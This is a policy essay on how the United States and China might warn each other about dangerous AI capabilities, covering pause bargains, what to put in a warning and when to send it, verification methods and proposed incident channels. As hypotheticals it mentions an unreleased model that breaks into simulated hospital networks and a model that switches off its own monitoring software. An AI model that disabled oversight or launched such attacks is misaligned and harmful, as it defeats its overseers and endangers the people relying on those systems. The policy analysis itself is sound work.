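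Paying the follower to pause can fail where sharing technology with it works. The gap would grow during the pause until the leader no longer feared the follower and stopped paying. A follower that expected this would start racing before it fell too far behind, so the leader would have no reason to pay at all. Sharing technology keeps the follower able to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

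Stafford and Trager also consider a case where one side can cheat unobserved, which sometimes ruins the deal. But a follower may have little reason to do secret research if the final breakthrough is far off or accidents would do serious harm, since it gets older discoveries from the leader anyway. If the follower can't see what the leader has discovered, the leader can share on a fixed schedule instead.

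They compare the bargain to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union at first negotiated only a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without the weapons objected to being permanently divided from those that had them, and won articles promising help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so.

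The treaty's record doesn't prove that sharing caused the restraint. Many countries relied on an ally's nuclear protection, and one historian denies that the treaty was a technology bargain. Some studies find that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons program less likely. The help also came with inspections, and AI has no equivalent of these yet.

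The AI counterpart of civilian nuclear power might be scanning Chinese hospitals' software for flaws or teaching Chinese laboratories how to keep models under control. The IDC analysts who complained that Chinese companies were shut out of Project Glasswing would presumably have welcomed the scanning. But knowledge that helps defenders find flaws can also help attackers, and Anthropic urges the United States not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Even safety knowledge carries some risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* argues that making a dangerous technology somewhat safer can persuade states to use a version they would otherwise have avoided.

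### What companies and governments did in 2026

AI executives mostly said they would slow down if others did. At the World Economic Forum in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. "I think so," he said. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but doubted that anyone could enforce it.

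Anthropic later proposed a pause on similar terms. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the company said that one laboratory would achieve much less by stopping alone, because its competitors would overtake it. It wanted leading laboratories in several countries to stop together, provided the pause could be verified. The commentary concludes that both the United States and China would have to take part.

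OpenAI did stop some work on its own. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the July break-in at Hugging Face had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare for new capabilities. Because the incident had happened to an outside company, OpenAI had little chance of hiding why it paused. The pause is therefore weak evidence that a company would stop after a crossing that only its own testers had seen.

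Anthropic came closer to that case in April, when it withheld the release of Mythos Preview but did not promise to stop research. The executives had said they feared that a competitor would not wait, and OpenAI, Anthropic's nearest competitor, put the comparable GPT-5.5 on sale about two weeks later.

Support for a joint slowdown grew over the summer. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that 1,224 employees of leading laboratories had signed a letter on the subject, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The letter, which later passed 1,300 signatures, asked the US government to build the ability to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Fudenberg and Koh note that Amodei called for pacing in September and that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. They also mention critics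 who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

Neither government took up the idea. Bessent argued that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. That is a good reason to refuse a one-sided pause, but a mutual pause would bind the United States only if China paused too. The Chinese foreign ministry responded to Amodei's call with criticism. The published terms of the dialogue and the incident channel don't commit either country to slow down.

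The two governments could prepare for a pause without promising one. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. Agreeing on test dates would be a useful start, since a laboratory can't quietly postpone a test that its rival is expecting.

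## How the content, timing and route of a warning change its effect

A government that warns a rival has to decide what to include, when to send the warning and who should deliver it, whether or not it also offers to pause. These choices affect how well the rival can prepare and how much it learns about the sender.

### Two notices about the same test

Suppose Washington decides to tell Beijing about the hospital test. It could send a detailed notice:

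> Last weekend an unreleased model at an American laboratory broke into copies of the networks of a hospital, a bank and a power company without human help. It succeeded in 27 of 30 attempts, usually within six hours. Each time it got in through an unreported flaw in the remote-access software listed below, then took over the backup servers. The laboratory had trained it on thousands of simulated networks, with three times the computing power it used for its last model. The software's maker will release a fix in two weeks. We expect other developers to have similar models within a year.

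Or it could send a minimal one:

> A model in the United States has crossed the agreed threshold for autonomous cyberattack. It remains inside the laboratory. Keep backup servers off your main networks and prepare to install security updates within days. We will write again in 30 days.

Hospital defenders and a rival laboratory would get different things from each piece of information. The minimal notice contains only the first two.

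| Information | What defenders can do with it | What a rival laboratory learns |
|---|---|---|
| The crossing | Start preparing | The capability is possible, and Americans have it |
| Advice on backups and updates | Follow it the same day | Almost nothing |
| The flaw | Switch off the software until the fix arrives | A way to attack anyone who hasn't |
| The score and the time taken | Judge how fast they must react to an intruder | How far behind its own model is |
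| The training method and computing power | Nothing | What to try, and roughly what it costs |
| The one-year forecast | Plan their spending | How long the Americans expect their lead to last |

Washington could leave out most of what a rival laboratory wants without hurting Chinese hospitals. Hospitals have no use for the training method, which would cut the Chinese engineers' search in the earlier example from six months to two. The six-hour figure would help both the laboratory and the hospitals. A hospital that reviews its alarms every morning would learn from it that it has to watch them overnight, but it would learn the same thing from a warning that said "within hours."

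It is harder to cut details without making the warning less believable. The flaw is the best evidence in the detailed notice, since Chinese engineers could confirm it in a day or two. But Chinese military hackers could also exploit it.

How much evidence Washington needs to share depends on what it wants Beijing to do. Suppose Beijing is 20% sure that the danger is real, and gives the detailed notice a likelihood ratio of ten and the minimal one a ratio of three. It would be 71% sure after the detailed notice and 43% sure after the minimal one. With the costs used earlier, patching hospital systems is worthwhile for Beijing if it is more than 35% sure, and slowing AI development if it is more than 60% sure. The minimal notice would therefore be enough to get the hospital systems patched, and Washington would need the detailed one only if it also wanted Beijing to slow down.

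Incident notices can also give a competitor useful information. *Incident reporting* proposes a US-China system with a short summary due within 48 hours, covering the failure, its effects, whether the developer has contained it and what happens next. It also proposes including a *model card*, a document that describes a model and its abilities, which would probably interest a competitor most. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that Washington cooperated with Moscow on permissive action links, a technology for keeping control of nuclear weapons. Similar help with AI safety could also advance Chinese AI, so RAND thinks it may be safer to avoid technical subjects and discuss risk management or incident reporting.

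### Reporting a category instead of a score

Suppose the best Chinese model gets into 3 of the same 30 networks, and Chinese laboratories have been adding about three a month. If Washington reports a score of 27, the laboratories learn that they are eight months behind. If it reports only "more than half", they learn that they are between four and nine months behind.

A category is also easier to believe than an exact number, like the rough grades in the earlier example. But defenders learn less from it about how urgent the danger is. A model that improves from 16 successes to 30 stays in the same category, so defenders would not be told about the improvement.

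Both governments should agree on the format of warnings before either has anything to report. In models of races, a leader that is far ahead may gain by revealing the exact gap, while one that is barely ahead would rather hide it. If the leader could choose the format once it had something to report, Beijing would take a vague warning as a sign that the gap was small.

Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* describes a possible template from China, a framework by Z.ai and Concordia that sorts models by what the developer should do with them. The developer can release a green-zone model in full, but should release a yellow-zone model in stages or restrict access to it, and should hold back a red-zone model until somebody has reviewed it. A message that a model is in the red zone would show how seriously the sender takes the danger without giving a score.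 The sender would still have to name the danger, because a hospital needs different precautions against a virus than against a network attack.

### When to send the warning

Washington could send the minimal notice at once and name the flaw when the fix comes out two weeks later. Chinese hospitals could take general precautions in the meantime, and a leak would help attackers little. The delay would be a small part of a lead time of 8 to 14 months. A biological danger has no fix to wait for, so the sender gains little by holding back general advice, though it might never be safe to send the details.

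Waiting until American hospitals were also ready would be riskier. Getting them ready might take many months, during which Chinese hospitals would be exposed without knowing it. If Beijing later learned the date of the test, it might conclude that Washington had been preparing an attack. A warning sent while both countries were still vulnerable would look more like news of a shared danger.

A warning would also look like another way of putting pressure on China if it arrived in the same week as new chip restrictions, such as those of November. The two governments could avoid this by writing to each other on the first of every month, even when they had nothing to report. The date of a message would then reveal little about when the test took place. The sender might have to hold a warning for up to a month, so urgent incidents would need a faster route.

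Regular messages would also keep the channel working. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, recommend routine exchanges between emergencies. They note that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a midair collision near Hainan in 2001. Calls on the two militaries' telephone link need 48 hours' notice. Kimmel, in *how trump and xi can do ai safety*, reports that the Chinese military did not connect a call from the US defense secretary during the 2023 spy balloon incident. A missed call can matter less for a capability warning than for news of an attack, because the receiver usually has months rather than hours to prepare.

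### Who should hear it, and from whom

A public warning reaches hospitals directly, including those in countries that have no channel to Washington. It is also more believable, since the sender would be publicly embarrassed if it were false. But it gives people like Zhou Hongyi of 360 an argument for racing. A confidential warning avoids this and can still protect hospitals, because China's health ministry could order them to isolate their backup servers without explaining why.

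Two states could promise to warn each other, but the leader usually crosses each threshold first, so it would send most of the early warnings. Karson and Koh want a channel that gives neither side an advantage, and that would be difficult if the channel carried capability warnings. A follower could partly offset the imbalance by reporting when it crossed the same threshold. If Washington sent a warning in March and Beijing reported its own crossing in November, Washington would learn that the gap had been about eight months. As in the race models, learning this could make Washington more or less careful, depending on the size of the gap.

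A trusted third party, such as a testing institute in a neutral country, could confirm that somebody had crossed a threshold without saying who. This would hide little if the institute served only the United States and China, because Beijing would ask its own laboratories and, if none of them had done it, conclude that the model was American. Its spies might still not know which American laboratory to target. The institute could also hide the date by reporting only twice a year, but that could use up six months of an eight-month lead time.

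A third party could make a warning more believable, since its staff would have seen the test. Both governments would have to trust those staff with access to an unreleased model. The UK's AISI already tests American models, but Beijing is unlikely to consider it neutral.

### Proving a result without revealing the model

Beijing could check the hospital claim without seeing the model. It could build 100 practice networks, hide a long random password in each and send Washington copies with a one-day deadline. If Washington sent back 50 correct passwords, Beijing would know that the Americans could get into at least half of the networks. Washington could withhold any other passwords it found to hide its full score. The test wouldn't prove that an AI did the work, because Washington's human hackers could have done it, but a short deadline and many networks would make that less likely. Beijing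 would also have to avoid copying a real hospital's network too closely, because that would give a rival the plans. The test needs no new technology, though no two governments appear to have tried it with AI.

A more ambitious method is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A laboratory would first publish a cryptographic hash of its model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces. It could then prove that a model with those weights had given particular answers, without showing the weights. In principle, it could also prove that the model's score had passed a threshold without disclosing the score.

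This kind of proof works on some language models, but slowly. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. If an attack took 1,000 such runs at 15 minutes each, the proofs would take more than ten days, and leading models are probably much larger. The proofs would also cover only the model's calculations, not whether the practice network was realistic or whether anyone had helped.

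*Confidential computing* is closer to practical use. A processor runs the test in a sealed area that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter, then signs a statement of which program it ran. Companies already sell AI chips that can do this. But researchers with physical access to such machines have extracted the keys used to sign the statements, and an owner with those keys could forge a statement. A hostile government would have reason to doubt the result, because the sender of the warning owns the machine and the chip would probably come from an American company. The technology may still be good enough for a company to prove something to a customer.

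### What specialists propose for the US-China channel

Most specialists expect the channel to deal with incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home, then agree on which ones to pass on. He thought the channel could remain useful when relations were tense, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

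Kyle Chan expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson divided incidents into deliberate attacks that use AI, and accidents or unexpected behavior during AI research. Karson and Koh include only events that endanger life or property and require an urgent, large-scale response.

These definitions can leave out even serious scares. American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East this spring because of a chatbot's false claim, according to unnamed sources cited in TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). Nobody was hurt, no agent broke into anything, and the error happened in intelligence work rather than AI research.

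Other proposals are broader. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing forum where the two countries would agree on definitions, set up incident notices, review incidents afterward and routinely exchange information on AI risks. Those exchanges could include capability warnings. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls for a way to define "urgent safety concerns", a term that could cover the crossing of a capability threshold.

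Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, mainly want regular contact. *Ahead of Beijing* describes their trip to Shanghai and Beijing in April, when they discussed loss of control with Chinese researchers, officials and industry representatives. They also presented the institute's method for spotting early signs of loss of control, which counts behavior in laboratory tests.

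The table shows how these proposals apply to the hospital test, which went as planned, and to a model that unexpectedly switches off its monitoring software in a laboratory.

| Proposal | Hospital test | Model that disables its monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Triolo: unauthorized access | No | No |
| Chan: serious harm | No | No |
| Sisson: research accidents and deliberate attacks | No | Yes |
| Karson and Koh: urgent danger to life or property | No | Probably not |
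| Godek and Elmgren: incidents and routine talks on risks | Perhaps, in routine talks | Perhaps, in routine talks |
| Institute for Security and Technology: signs of loss of control | No | Yes |
| Center for American Progress: urgent safety concerns | Depends on the definition | Depends on the definition |

None of them clearly covers the hospital test. Two clearly cover a crossing, but only when it mainly reveals a hazard, and warnings about such crossings are the least likely to make a rival race. A channel with this scope would therefore avoid the most provocative messages, but it would not warn Chinese hospitals about a new kind of attack.

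The governments may not have the information to send. No US federal law or rule specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to Lee and Hedlin, so Washington might never hear about the hospital test. The main federal center for testing AI has a $15 million annual budget, compared with almost $90 million for AISI. Beijing has broad power over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of China's most experienced specialists work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's best models.

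It is also unclear who would receive a warning. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution is clearly in charge of evaluating models or of risk talks with China. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies, because political disputes are more likely to disrupt military contacts. Civilian agencies would also be better recipients of a capability warning, because an army is more likely to interpret it as news of a weapon.

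*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes the planned dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy between rivals. They have no means of enforcement or verification, so either side could choose to add a capability warning, but the other would have to take it on trust. Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would set "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

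An existing idea, that the US and China repair software flaws together, would cover part of a cyber warning without being called one. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked seven former officials with experience of US-China talks and six people involved in unofficial AI safety talks to rate twelve topics for the dialogue. The former officials thought only two had a better than even chance of leading to progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The poll was small and drew on Kimmel's contacts and people they recommended. But if the two governments did agree to repair software together, Washington could pass on fixes and the advice in the minimal notice without disclosing its model's score.
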